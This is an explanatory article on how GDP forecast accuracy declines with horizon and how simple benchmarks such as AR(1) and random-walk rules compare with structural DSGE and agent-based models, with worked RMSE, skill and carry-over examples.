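# GDP forecasts by horizon: how accuracy falls, and how often simple benchmarks beat structural models

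## GDP forecasts, simple benchmarks and structural models

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Statistical agencies publish it every quarter. Central banks, finance ministries and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast it because interest rates, budgets and debt plans depend on where the economy is heading. The forecasts are rough. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) reports that the IMF's one-year-ahead growth forecasts for advanced economies, where annual growth of 2% is ordinary, miss by about 1.3 percentage points on average, and that decades of new methods have improved accuracy only modestly.

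A simple benchmark forecasts GDP by extrapolating from past figures with a statistical rule that contains almost no economics. A structural model derives GDP from stated assumptions about how households, firms, banks and government behave. Testing whether the added economics makes forecasts more accurate takes some care, starting with what "GDP" means in a forecast.

### Four ways to state the same growth

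Nominal GDP values output at current prices, so it rises when a country produces more or when prices go up. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) recommends real GDP for showing how output has changed over time, and most comparisons of forecast accuracy use it too. In the third quarter of 2026, US nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% and real GDP at 4.3%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A nominal GDP forecast can be right by accident if it overestimates inflation and underestimates output growth by similar amounts.

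Those two percentages are annualised, so they show how much GDP would grow in a year if the quarter's pace lasted for four quarters. In an example from BEA, real GDP rose from $10,493.1 billion in the third quarter of 2003 to $10,597.1 billion in the fourth. The ratio is 1.0099, so the economy grew 1.0% at a quarterly rate. Raising the ratio to the fourth power gives growth of 4.0% at an annual rate. European agencies usually lead with the quarterly rate.

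Annual-average growth compares the average level of GDP in one calendar year with the average in the year before. It can differ a lot from growth within the year. Suppose quarterly GDP is 100, 101, 102 and 103 in the first year, then stays at 103 throughout the second. GDP doesn't grow during the second year, but annual-average growth is 1.5% because the second year starts above the first year's average. A forecaster who publishes an annual figure in February therefore already has part of the answer from the previous year's quarters.

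Researchers often work with the log level, the natural logarithm of real GDP. Its change from one quarter to the next, times 100, is very nearly the percentage growth rate. The quarterly changes sum to the total change over a longer period, so errors in forecasting them sum to the error in the log level.

The table uses a forecast of 0.5% GDP growth in each of the next four quarters and an outcome of 0.3% in each, and assumes that GDP was flat through the year before.

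| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per quarter | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| Growth per quarter, annual rate | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.8 |
| Annual-average growth | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| Log level (×100) after four quarters, above its start | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The same forecasting mistake gives an error of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the measure. The measures can also rank forecasts differently. If a forecast of growth is 0.2 points too high in one quarter and 0.2 too low in the next, both growth figures are wrong, but the forecast level of GDP at the end is right. Comparing errors from different studies therefore means little until they are in the same units.

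### How far ahead

The horizon is how far ahead a forecast looks, and there are two ways to count it. On 25 November 2026, the last published US GDP figure was for the third quarter, and the fourth quarter was more than half over. That day, the economist Menzie Chinn reported in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026) that GDPNow, a running estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, showed growth slowing from 4.3% to 2.9% in the fourth quarter. Economists call an estimate for a quarter that is under way, or that has ended without a published figure, a nowcast.

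That nowcast has a horizon of one quarter if we count from the last published figure, and zero if we count from the calendar quarter in which the forecast is made. Under the second convention, "one quarter ahead" means the first quarter of 2027. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a paper on how to score forecasts, counts from the last published figure, so its one-quarter-ahead forecast is for the current quarter. We do the same from here on, which usually means adding one quarter to the horizons in studies that count from the current quarter. The convention matters because errors grow with the horizon as more unforeseen events pile up, so a model can look better than its rival just because its horizon was a quarter shorter.

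### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a simple forecasting rule that a more elaborate model ought to beat. The simplest is constant average growth, which uses the average growth rate of past quarters as the forecast for every future quarter, regardless of the current state of the economy.

At the opposite extreme from the constant-average forecast, the random walk forecast for every future quarter is the latest growth rate. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) uses the same rule for US inflation, where the forecast for any later month equals today's value. For GDP the term is ambiguous, because some economists apply it to the log level instead of to growth. A random walk in the log level with a steady upward drift gives the same forecast as the constant average.

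An AR(1), or first-order autoregression, lies between the two:

next quarter's growth = average + φ × (this quarter's growth − average)

The forecaster estimates the average and φ from past data. If φ is 0, the rule reduces to constant average growth, and if φ is 1, it becomes the random walk in growth. For GDP growth, φ is usually well below 1, so the effect of an unusually good or bad quarter partly carries over to the next one and then fades.

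US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1% for the quarter. If average quarterly growth is 0.6% and φ is 0.4 (round numbers chosen for the example), growth was 0.5 points above average, so the forecast for the next quarter is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80%. For the quarter after that, the forecaster treats the 0.80% forecast as the actual figure and gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68%. Repeating the step gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.63% for the following quarter.

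| Quarters ahead | Constant average | Random walk in growth | AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60% | 1.10% | 0.80% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 1.10% | 0.68% |
| 3 | 0.60% | 1.10% | 0.63% |
| Total | 1.8% | 3.3% | 2.1% |

By the third quarter, the AR(1) forecast is almost the same as the constant-average forecast. Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, iterate their AR(1) in this way for up to three years. Agyekum and Obese instead fit a separate equation for each horizon, which links the value several months ahead directly to today's. Both methods are called AR(1).

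A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several series together, each from the recent past of all of them. If it includes GDP growth, inflation and an interest rate, its growth forecast can fall after a rate rise, provided that growth tended to fall after past rate rises. With seven series and four quarters of history, a VAR needs 29 coefficients per equation (7 × 4, plus a constant) and 203 in all, while forty years of data supply only 160 quarters. Many of the estimates will then reflect chance patterns in the sample. A Bayesian VAR (BVAR) deals with this by starting from a simple assumption, often that each series follows its own random walk, and moving the coefficients away from it only as far as the data justify. On paper, it is the hardest of the usual benchmarks to beat, but whether the added complexity improves GDP forecasts depends on the country and the period.

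### Three families of structural model

The oldest structural models are large systems of equations. Jan Tinbergen built the first national one for the Netherlands, and later versions grew to hundreds or thousands of equations. One equation might link household spending to past income, another investment to interest rates. Modellers choose the variables in each equation partly from theory and estimate the coefficients by regression on past data. They need long histories of the national accounts, plus assumed future paths for variables the system doesn't explain, such as oil prices. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticized using these systems to judge policy. He argued that people adapt their behaviour to the policy in force, so coefficients estimated under an old policy will shift under a new one.

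Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models are largely a response to Lucas's critique. The modeller specifies the goals and constraints of households and firms, assumes that they look ahead and choose the best available plan, and solves for the prices and quantities at which all the plans are consistent. Random shocks, for example to productivity, then make the economy fluctuate. These models need little data. The Smets–Wouters model of the euro area uses seven series: real GDP, consumption, investment, employment, real wages, inflation and a short-term interest rate. The modeller also sets prior ranges for the parameters.

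Agent-based models drop both the optimising and the solving. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) defines them as models that calculate each variable from values computed earlier, with no equation that sets demand equal to supply. For example, the model of Wiese and colleagues covers 18 industries in quarterly steps, with one simulated household or firm for every 1,000 real ones. Each quarter, firms guess their demand, set production targets, and then hire and fire. Households work out their income and what they can spend. The housing, credit and goods markets follow in that order, and buyers and sellers may fail to match. At the end of the quarter, everyone's accounts change and some firms go bankrupt. Because the results depend partly on chance, the researchers run the simulation 1,000 times.

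Wiese and colleagues' model needs a great deal of data. They draw on OECD tables of which industries buy from which, IMF quarterly series, World Bank tax data, central bank policy rates, company accounts and a European survey of household wealth and debt. They still had to calibrate seven behavioural parameters that no data set records. They started from the IIASA model, an agent-based model of Austria that Sebastian Poledna and co-authors developed at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) and published in 2023. That model has no free parameters of this kind, because its builders took every value from data or estimated it from time series.

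Central banks accept the effort that structural models take because they need to answer "what if" questions, such as what happens to output if the policy rate goes up by a point or the government cuts income tax. An AR(1) in GDP growth can't be used to answer these questions because it contains no interest rate and no tax. A VAR may contain the interest rate, but its coefficients describe how the economy moved under past policy, which is the problem Lucas raised. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona list tax reforms, industrial policy and economic crises among the scenarios policymakers can simulate with structural models. Agent-based models are increasingly used for this work. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which presents software for running them, describes their growing use at policy institutions, and the Bank of Canada has its own extension of the IIASA model.

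Equilibrium models achieve consistency through strong simplifications, such as using one representative household in place of millions, while the rules in an agent-based model can look arbitrary. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona think forecasting can partly solve the problem of arbitrary rules, since modellers can remove an assumption that doesn't improve the forecasts.

### Testing on the past

A model with enough coefficients can fit history closely and still forecast badly, so a fair test scores it on quarters not used to fit it. The usual method is a backtest, in which the researcher fits the model on data up to a past date, forecasts the following quarters, records the errors, then moves the date forward and repeats. Agyekum and Obese refit their models every month. Wiese and colleagues calibrated their model on data from 1990 to early 2013, then forecast from 20 starting dates between 2013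 and 2017 in each of 38 countries.

Evaluating forecasts requires attention to data revisions as well as dates, because GDP figures change after they are first published. In the United States, BEA publishes an advance estimate about a month after the quarter ends, followed by second and third estimates at monthly intervals, annual updates, and a comprehensive update roughly every five years. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) compared the advance estimates for 1999–2022 with the latest figures. Upward and downward revisions to real growth cancelled out on average, but the typical revision was 1.21 percentage points at an annual rate. This can't be compared directly with the IMF's typical forecast error of 1.3 points, because 1.21 points at an annual rate is only about 0.3% of one quarter's GDP, while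 the IMF's error is for a whole year.

Revisions to single quarters can be much larger. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) tracks growth estimates for the first quarter of 1977. The first estimate was 5.2%. It rose to 7.5% within three months and 9.6% by late 1980, then fell to 5.6% by early 1986 and was 5.0% in 2000.

Using revised data gives a backtest the benefit of hindsight. For the third quarter of 2026, BEA's advance estimate of growth was an annual rate of 3.4%, or about 0.8% for the quarter, from which the AR(1) above would have forecast 0.68% for the next quarter. A month later the published figure was 4.3% and the forecast 0.80%. Anyone who re-runs the exercise in 2030 with the data published then will get a third forecast, which no forecaster in 2026 could have made.

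Real-time data are the figures as they stood on the forecast date, so they exclude later revisions. Each dated snapshot is called a vintage. Croushore and Stark's team at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia built the standard US collection, with vintages from November 1965 onwards, largely by typing in numbers from old printed publications. A backtest is called "pseudo-real-time" if it limits each forecast to the periods that had data available at the time but uses today's revised figures for them.

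How much data revisions distort a comparison between models depends on which series each model uses. Central banks' interest rates are hardly revised after publication, whereas *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions* (2020) found substantial differences between vintages of euro-area inflation and unemployment. Agyekum and Obese ran eight models on both revised and real-time data and found little difference in accuracy. This is only weak evidence that revisions matter little for GDP forecasts, because their target was consumer-price inflation, which the authorities barely revise. One of their machine-learning models relied heavily on a second price index when trained on revised data but made almost no use of it in real time.

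The researcher must also choose which vintage of the data to score forecasts against. *Forecaster's Dilemma* uses the vintage dated two quarters after the target quarter, while Agyekum and Obese use the latest revised values.

### Root mean squared error

Most studies summarize forecast errors with the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error.

| Quarter | Forecast | Outcome | Error (points) | Squared error |
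|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.8% | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.7% | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −0.4% | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The squared errors add up to 1.06, their average is 0.265, and the RMSE is 0.51 percentage points. The average error, ignoring signs, is 0.35 points. The one bad quarter accounts for 94% of the squared total, so an RMSE over a period with a deep recession mostly reflects the errors made during the recession. To compare two models, researchers usually calculate the percentage by which one RMSE is lower than the other and test whether the gap could be due to chance.

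An RMSE for a given horizon normally pools forecasts from many starting dates that all look equally far ahead. Wiese and colleagues calculate theirs along the forecast path, so their one-year figure averages the squared errors of all the quarters up to that point. If the four rows above were a single forecast made at the start of the year, the path RMSE at one year would be 0.51, while the error in the fourth quarter alone is 1.0. Path RMSEs therefore rise more slowly with the horizon, and a model's accuracy one quarter ahead also improves its three-year score.

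## Why accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens

GDP growth has some momentum, but that momentum fades within a few quarters, while unforeseen events keep occurring. An AR(1) model lets us calculate both effects exactly. The same calculation shows why a forecast can look useless or reasonably good at a given horizon, depending on whether the researcher scores growth or the level of GDP.

### How quickly a growth forecast loses its value

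An AR(1) model forecasts that a fraction φʰ of today's gap between growth and its average will remain after h quarters. Any difference between that forecast and the outcome comes from later shocks, which can't be predicted from past growth.

Let V be the variance of growth, which is the average squared gap. The forecast accounts for φ²ʰ × V of it, because multiplying a quantity by φʰ multiplies its variance by the square of φʰ. Future shocks account for the remaining (1 − φ²ʰ) × V, and that is the forecast's mean squared error. A forecaster who always predicts average growth has a mean squared error of V. Skill is the share of V that a forecast removes, so:

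skill at horizon h = φ²ʰ

With φ = 0.4, skill is 16% one quarter ahead, 2.6% at two quarters and 0.4% at three.

A φ of 0.4 is realistic for the United States. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, estimate it at 0.42 for 1996 to early 2016, which gives a skill of 18%, 3% and 0.5% one, two and three quarters ahead. Germany has had less momentum. Tödter (2010), in *How useful is the carry-over effect for short-term economic forecasting?*, found a correlation of only 0.085 between one quarter's growth and the next from 1991 to 2007. At that value, an AR(1) has a skill of less than 1% even for the next quarter. Adding 2008 and 2009, which included two very bad quarters in a row, raises the correlation to 0.26 and the skill to 7%, so one recession accounts for most of the measured momentum. Tödter's AR(1) forecasts for Germany were consistently worse than those from even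 simpler rules.

The formula also overstates the AR(1)'s accuracy, because it assumes that the forecaster knows φ and average growth exactly. Breitung and Knüppel generated artificial data from an AR(1) with φ = 0.42, estimated a forecasting equation on about 100 quarters and scored 50 forecasts. One quarter ahead, the mean squared error was 12% below the variance of the outcomes, compared with 18% under the formula. Two quarters ahead, it was 3% above the variance, even though the forecasting model had the right form. Part of the shortfall arises because they measured the variance around the average of the quarters being forecast, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

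Good long-range forecasts should stay close to average growth. If forecasters use their information well, the variance of outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts plus the variance of the errors, so the forecasts must vary less as the errors grow. Isiklar and Lahiri (2006), in *How far ahead can we forecast?*, looked for this pattern in the surveys of Consensus Economics, which polls more than 600 forecasters every month. They used the average forecast of annual growth in 18 rich countries between 1989 and 2004, with 24 monthly forecasts for each year, starting in January of the year before. For Austria, Belgium, Denmark and several others, the first forecasts were between 2% and 3% whatever growth turned out to be. In most countries the forecasts hardly changed for about six months, then spread out as the year approached.

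### Why errors in the level keep growing

Suppose the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. One quarter ahead, the only error is the first shock, so the RMSE is 0.50 for both growth and the log level.

Two quarters ahead, the forecast errors for growth and the level differ. The growth error is the second shock plus 0.4 times the first. The level error is the sum of both quarters' growth errors, or 1.4 times the first shock plus the second. Its variance is (1.96 + 1) × 0.25 = 0.74, which gives an RMSE of 0.86. By the fourth quarter, the level error is 1.62 times the first shock, 1.56 times the second and 1.4 times the third, plus all of the fourth, which gives an RMSE of 1.42.

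| Quarters ahead | RMSE, quarterly growth | RMSE, log level (×100) | Skill, quarterly growth | Skill, log level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 2.6% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1.42 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 12 | 0.55 | 2.75 | 0% | 2% |

The growth error levels off at 0.55, the standard deviation of growth. Growth in any one quarter reflects mainly recent shocks, because the effects of older ones have faded, so the error can't exceed that of a forecast that always predicts average growth. The level of GDP, however, keeps the effect of every shock, because an AR(1) in growth has no mechanism for recovering lost output. Each shock eventually moves the level by 1/(1 − φ), or 1.67, times its own size. The mean squared error of the level therefore rises by about the same amount each quarter, and the RMSE grows roughly with the square root of the horizon.

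The last column compares the AR(1) with a forecast that adds average growth every quarter. The AR(1) forecasts growth better only in the first two or three quarters, but this keeps its forecast of the level of GDP more accurate afterwards. That advantage shrinks only relative to the total error, which keeps growing. A researcher who scores level forecasts one year ahead will therefore still find a gap between the two models, even though their growth forecasts for the fourth quarter are equally useless.

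Measuring skill at forecasting the level of GDP requires a comparison with a forecast that starts from the latest figure. Breitung and Knüppel point out that comparing the error with the variation in the level itself is misleading. GDP trends upwards and so varies enormously over a long sample, which makes almost any forecast look close to perfect. They recommend testing forecasts of the quarterly changes instead, since the error in the level is the sum of the errors in those changes.

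### Shocks, the long-run growth rate and the starting data

New shocks are one source of error, and they often come from abroad. In *Evaluation of economic forecasts for Austria*, Fortin, Koch and Weyerstrass (2020) traced errors in Austrian GDP forecasts to wrong assumptions about EU GDP and the oil price.

A forecaster can also misjudge the long-run growth rate. An estimate that is too high by 0.1 points a quarter makes a forecast of the level of GDP too high by about 0.1% after one quarter, 0.4% after a year and 1.2% after three years. This error grows in proportion to the horizon, while the effect of the shocks grows only with the square root of the horizon. With the shocks above, an error of 0.1 points a quarter still takes more than 17 years to match their effect, and an error of 0.2 points takes between four and five years.

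Even careful forecasters make mistakes of this size. With these shocks, the average of twenty years of quarterly growth has a standard error of about 0.09 points. That assumes the true average stayed constant, which it clearly did not in some countries. Isiklar and Lahiri found that the first forecasts for each year drifted upwards for Ireland and downwards for Japan between 1991 and 2002, as forecasters slowly revised their estimates of normal growth. Irish growth still repeatedly exceeded the forecasts made in December of the same year. A wrong growth rate pushes all forecasts in the same direction, whereas shocks cause errors in both directions over a long evaluation period.

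The starting data add a third error, because the statistical agency will revise the latest GDP growth figure. Suppose it raises the figure by 0.3 points, about the typical revision that Fixler and colleagues found for the United States. The level of GDP was then already 0.3 points higher than the forecaster thought. With the revised figure, the AR(1) would also have forecast growth 0.12 points higher in the next quarter, 0.05 points higher in the one after, and so on. The forecast of the level of GDP is therefore too low by 0.42 points after one quarter, and the gap eventually settles at 0.50.

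The table combines the three sources of error for an AR(1) forecast of the log level. The sources are independent, so the last column is the square root of the sum of their squares. An AR(1) starts from the latest growth rate, so an error in the estimated average growth rate takes about a quarter to show up in full.

| Quarters ahead | New shocks | Average growth wrong by 0.1 | Latest figure revised by 0.3 | Together |
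|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1.54 |
| 12 | 2.75 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 3.01 |

One quarter ahead, the revision accounts for about 40% of the squared error. Three years ahead, it accounts for 3%, and misjudging average growth accounts for 14%. Better data on the present would help the shortest forecasts most, and a better estimate of long-run growth would help the longest ones most, but most of the error at both horizons comes from shocks.

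Revisions may matter more in some countries than in others. In Finland, Ireland, Norway, Portugal and Switzerland, annual growth varied much more than the forecasts made in December of the same year. Isiklar and Lahiri compared the forecasts with figures published in the middle of the following year, and they suggest large revisions in between as one possible reason for the difference.

### Carry-over in annual forecasts

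Most published forecasts are for annual-average growth, and their errors shrink in steps as the quarters that feed into the two yearly averages become known. Growth in the first quarter of this year raises all four of this year's quarters and none of last year's, so it counts in full. Growth in the fourth quarter of this year raises only one quarter in four and counts for a quarter. Growth in the fourth quarter of last year raises all of this year's quarters but also one of last year's, so it counts for three quarters. Tödter writes the whole sum as an approximation:

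annual growth ≈ ¼ Q2 + ½ Q3 + ¾ Q4 (last year's quarterly growth rates) + Q1 + ¾ Q2 + ½ Q3 + ¼ Q4 (this year's)

The part that comes from last year, called the carry-over, is the growth the country would record if GDP stayed all year at its level in last year's fourth quarter.

The squared weights show how much uncertainty remains at each stage. All seven squares add up to 44/16, and the three from last year add up to 14/16. Once those three quarters are known, 30/44 (68%) of the variance of annual growth remains. This is Tödter's figure for independent quarters. If growth has momentum, the known quarters also help predict the later ones, so uncertainty falls faster. The right-hand column shows the result for φ = 0.4.

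| Latest quarter known | Variance left, independent quarters | Variance left, φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 of last year | 98% | 92% |
| Q3 of last year | 89% | 76% |
| Q4 of last year | 68% | 51% |
| Q1 of this year | 32% | 21% |
| Q2 of this year | 11% | 6% |
| Q3 of this year | 2% | 1% |

Monthly data bring the 68% down to 56%, according to *The carry-over effect and its value in forecasting annual growth rates*, Tödter's later article.

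Germany in 2009 is an extreme case. GDP fell by 2.4% in the last quarter of 2008 and by 3.5% in the first quarter of 2009, then rose in each of the next three quarters. Annual growth was still about −4.9% because the recovery started from such a low level. Tödter calculates what a forecaster would have predicted for 2009 by combining the known quarters with average growth for the rest. The prediction was +1.5% with data up to early 2008, −1.2% with data for all of 2008, and −5.2% after the first quarter of 2009. The last of these was already close to the outcome.

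Forecasters improve their forecasts before the year's first GDP figure comes out. Isiklar and Lahiri measured how much the squared error of the Consensus forecasts fell from one month to the next. In most countries the largest gains came between December and March, 13 to 10 months before the end of the year being forecast. The first-quarter GDP figure comes out in late April in the United States and Britain, and in the second half of May in most other countries. They suggest that forecasters learn from monthly data such as employment and industrial production, and from the release of the previous year's GDP. Much earlier news adds less because its effect has mostly faded or is already included in the previous year's level of GDP, and news from late in the year can affect only a quarter or two.

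Carry-over makes annual forecasts easy to misread. Tödter used the constant-average rule to forecast German growth over the coming four quarters compared with the previous four. Adding carry-over, which the rule had previously left out, cut its RMSE from 1.37 to 1.00 percentage points for the years before the financial crisis. This 27% improvement comes entirely from the arithmetic of carry-over. A structural model that starts from the latest quarterly figures gets the same gain, so its annual forecasts should be compared with a benchmark that also starts from them.

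### The content horizon

Beyond some horizon, a forecast is no more accurate than simply predicting the average. In *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, John Galbraith set out a way to measure this limit and applied it to inflation and GDP growth in the United States and Canada. His "forecast content" is the skill defined above, and the content horizon is the last horizon at which it is positive. Weather forecasters have long worked with a similar limit, and daily temperature forecasts for the public seldom go beyond seven days.

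Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, estimated content horizons for the same two countries with data from 1969 to early 2004. They fitted autoregressions with up to four lags, diffusion-index models, and mixtures of the two on the first half of the sample, then forecast through the second half. The diffusion-index models condensed 229 series for Canada and 203 for the United States into at most four common factors. For quarterly US GDP growth, even the best method never reached a skill of 10%. Skill stayed above 5% for one quarter and above 2% for two. Forecasts for Canada were slightly better, with a skill above 10% at one quarter.

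Economists often publish GDP forecasts for horizons so long that average growth is the best forecast. Galbraith and Tkacz reviewed about eighty published forecasting studies and found that the typical study of US GDP forecast up to eight quarters ahead, and the longest up to forty. They don't call this a mistake, because someone planning a budget needs a number for year three, however accurate it is. But they think forecasters should say that the best number at that distance is average growth.

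*Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices*, by Brisson, Campbell and Galbraith, reports that diffusion-index models, which draw on more data, improved short-horizon forecasts of output, but it found no evidence that they could extend the maximum forecast horizon.

Breitung and Knüppel tested forecasts made by people instead of models. They took the average Consensus forecast of quarterly GDP growth for the G7 countries and the euro area, and applied two statistical tests rather than simply comparing errors. The variance test checks whether the mean squared error is clearly smaller than the variance of the outcomes. The correlation test checks whether growth tends to be higher when forecasters predicted that it would be. The study started with the current quarter and lengthened the horizon until the forecasts failed. Most samples had 79 quarters, from 1996 to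 early 2016, and the euro area sample had 48. The horizons in the table are one quarter longer than the study's because the table counts the current quarter as the first.

| Economy | Longest useful horizon in quarters, variance test | Correlation test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 3 |
| Euro area | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 2 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 4 |
| Italy | 2 | 6 |
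| Canada | 2 | 2 |
| France | 3 | 5 |
| Median | 2.5 | 3 |

The wide gaps for Italy and France may come from bias. Forecasts that are always half a point too high can still rise and fall with growth, and so pass the correlation test, while having errors no smaller than those from using the average as the forecast.

Two or three quarters is a little further than Galbraith and Tkacz's models reached, but the survey forecasters had more recent data. They answer in the last month of a quarter, when they have monthly figures for most of that quarter, while the models used no data after the last full quarter.

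Isiklar and Lahiri conclude that annual forecasts have little value more than 18 months before the end of the target year, which looks like a much longer limit than two or three quarters. At that point, in July of the year before, the last quarter of the target year is typically seven quarters past the latest published GDP figure. Carry-over explains most of the difference, because annual growth depends partly on quarterly growth in the year before, starting with the second quarter. That quarter has just ended in July, so forecasters who can see two or three quarters ahead can say little about a year's growth until about then, and a good deal afterwards.

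Isiklar and Lahiri's 18-month figure depends on their choice of benchmark, because it comes from comparing each forecast with the first one made for the same year. In most countries the errors began to shrink only after that point, although in Germany, Ireland and Spain every extra month helped. They also compared the forecasts with a rule that growth will match the previous year's. In seven countries, including the United States and Germany, forecasters beat this rule from the start or almost from the start, while in Ireland and Portugal they did so only 10 or 11 months before the year ended. The rule has an unfair advantage at long horizons, because last year's growth isn't known yet when the forecaster writes. In most cases, forecasters did better at every horizon than rules based on growth two years earlier or the ten-year average. A forecaster can beat the ten-year average 24 months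 ahead with a better estimate of the country's current long-run growth rate, without foreseeing any particular quarter.

None of these horizons is a hard limit, because an AR(1) always keeps a little skill (φ²ʰ never reaches zero) and tests on short samples miss small amounts. In Breitung and Knüppel's simulation with φ = 0.42, the two tests most often gave a useful horizon of one quarter, and they showed useful forecasts at four quarters, the longest horizon tried, in only 1–3% of the trials. Their benchmark is also strict, because it uses the average growth of the evaluation period itself. The 2021 journal version adds a comparison with the average that a forecaster could have calculated at the time. Galbraith and Tkacz warn that a change in long-run growth can instead lengthen the measured horizon, by making a series look more persistent than it is. This makes the short horizons they found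 for GDP more convincing.

Central banks nevertheless publish forecasts for three years ahead, and Eurosystem staff have done so since 2016. Breitung and Knüppel explain their results for a wider public in the Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018). The first quarter that counts towards growth in the third calendar year is the second quarter of the year before it, at least seven quarters past the last published figure. They conclude that no informative forecast of GDP growth is possible that far ahead. They still see a use for the projections as scenarios of how the economy would develop under the assumed paths for interest rates.

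### What helps at the shortest horizon

If forecasters can see only a few quarters ahead, most of the room for improvement is in forecasts of the current quarter, or nowcasts. *Bells and Whistles of Nowcasting Models* (García-Albán and González-Astudillo, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper from September, tests which refinements improve nowcasts of US GDP. It starts with a dynamic factor model, which extracts one common business-cycle signal from 25 data series and infers GDP growth from it. The researchers added four features in all 16 combinations and used each version to make seven forecasts for each quarter from 2015 to 2024. To see whether each feature still helps when the others are present, they compared pairs of models that differed only in that feature.

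The clearest gain came from letting each series respond to last period's signal as well as the current one, so that the model can handle series that lead or lag the cycle. This change cut the squared error by 16.8% on average, or roughly 9% in RMSE, and improved the forecast probabilities of unusually high growth. Letting the size of shocks change over time helped mainly before the pandemic. Special treatment of extreme observations did not clearly improve the central forecast, even in 2020.

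The remaining feature lets long-run growth drift instead of holding it fixed. It lowered the squared error by 13.3% on average, with the largest gain after the pandemic, but that estimate is very uncertain. It also made the model 3–4% worse at judging the risk of very weak growth.

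## Measuring an improvement over a rival model

Studies report improvements over a rival model in several units, and the same improvement can look twice as large in one unit as in another. The choice of rival can matter even more. In a study of Austria, the IIASA model's error in forecasting GDP three years ahead is 49% lower than one benchmark's and 3% higher than another's.

### Ratios and percentages

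The plainest measure is the RMSE ratio:

RMSE ratio = model's RMSE / rival's RMSE

If the model's RMSE divided by the rival's is below 1, the model was more accurate. Both RMSEs must cover the same quarters, because some periods are much harder to forecast than others. Fair (2018), in *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts*, puts a common forecast period first among the rules for such comparisons.

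Most studies turn the ratio into a percentage, the relative improvement:

relative improvement = (rival's RMSE − model's RMSE) / rival's RMSE = 1 − RMSE ratio

If the rival's RMSE is 2.0 and the model's is 1.5, the improvement is 25%. The maximum is 100%, for a model that makes no errors, but there is no minimum. A model with an RMSE of 6.0 would score −200% against the same rival.

Some researchers divide by the better model's RMSE instead. The same gap of 0.5 is then a 33% improvement, and the percentage rises without limit as the better model's RMSE approaches zero.

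| Rival's RMSE | Model's RMSE | RMSE ratio | Gap divided by rival's RMSE | Gap divided by better model's RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 5% | 5% |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 33% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 300% |

Some of the improvements that Wiese and colleagues report for their 38 countries exceed 100%, so they can't be percentages of the rival's error.

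The choice of denominator can decide which model looks better on average. Suppose a model's error is a quarter of its rival's in one country and one and a half times its rival's in five others. Dividing by the lower RMSE in each country gives +300% once and −50% five times, an average improvement of 8%. Dividing by the rival's RMSE gives +75% once and −50% five times, an average loss of 29%. The geometric mean of the ratios avoids this problem because halving the error and doubling it cancel out. By that measure, the model's error here is 11% above the rival's. Percentages below use the rival's RMSE as the denominator.

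Skill also measures relative improvement, but it uses squared errors and always compares against the constant-average forecast. Squaring makes gains look bigger, so a 10% cut in RMSE becomes a 19% cut in squared error, and a 30% cut becomes a 51% cut. An AR(1) can reach a skill of 18% for next quarter's US growth, which means its RMSE is only 9% below that of the constant average.

### Counting wins and comparing probabilities

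One recession can dominate an RMSE, so some researchers also report the share of cases won, meaning those where the model's error was smaller than the rival's. A case can be a quarter, a horizon or a country.

Counting the quarters in which a model beats its rival ignores the size of each win. Suppose a model misses by 0.3 points in 19 ordinary quarters and by 3.0 in one recession quarter, while its rival misses by 0.4 and 2.0. The model is more accurate in 95% of the quarters, but its RMSE is 0.73 against the rival's 0.59. The rival is the better choice for someone who mainly wants a warning of recessions.

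Economists who estimate models by Bayesian methods, as they usually do for DSGE models and BVARs, often compare them with a Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = probability of the observed data under model A / probability of the observed data under model B

The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under model A divided by their probability under model B. Multiplying it by the odds a researcher gave model A before seeing the data gives the odds afterward. For continuous data such as GDP growth, the probabilities are densities, and the researcher can calculate them one quarter at a time from the density each model gave to the next figure, given the earlier ones.

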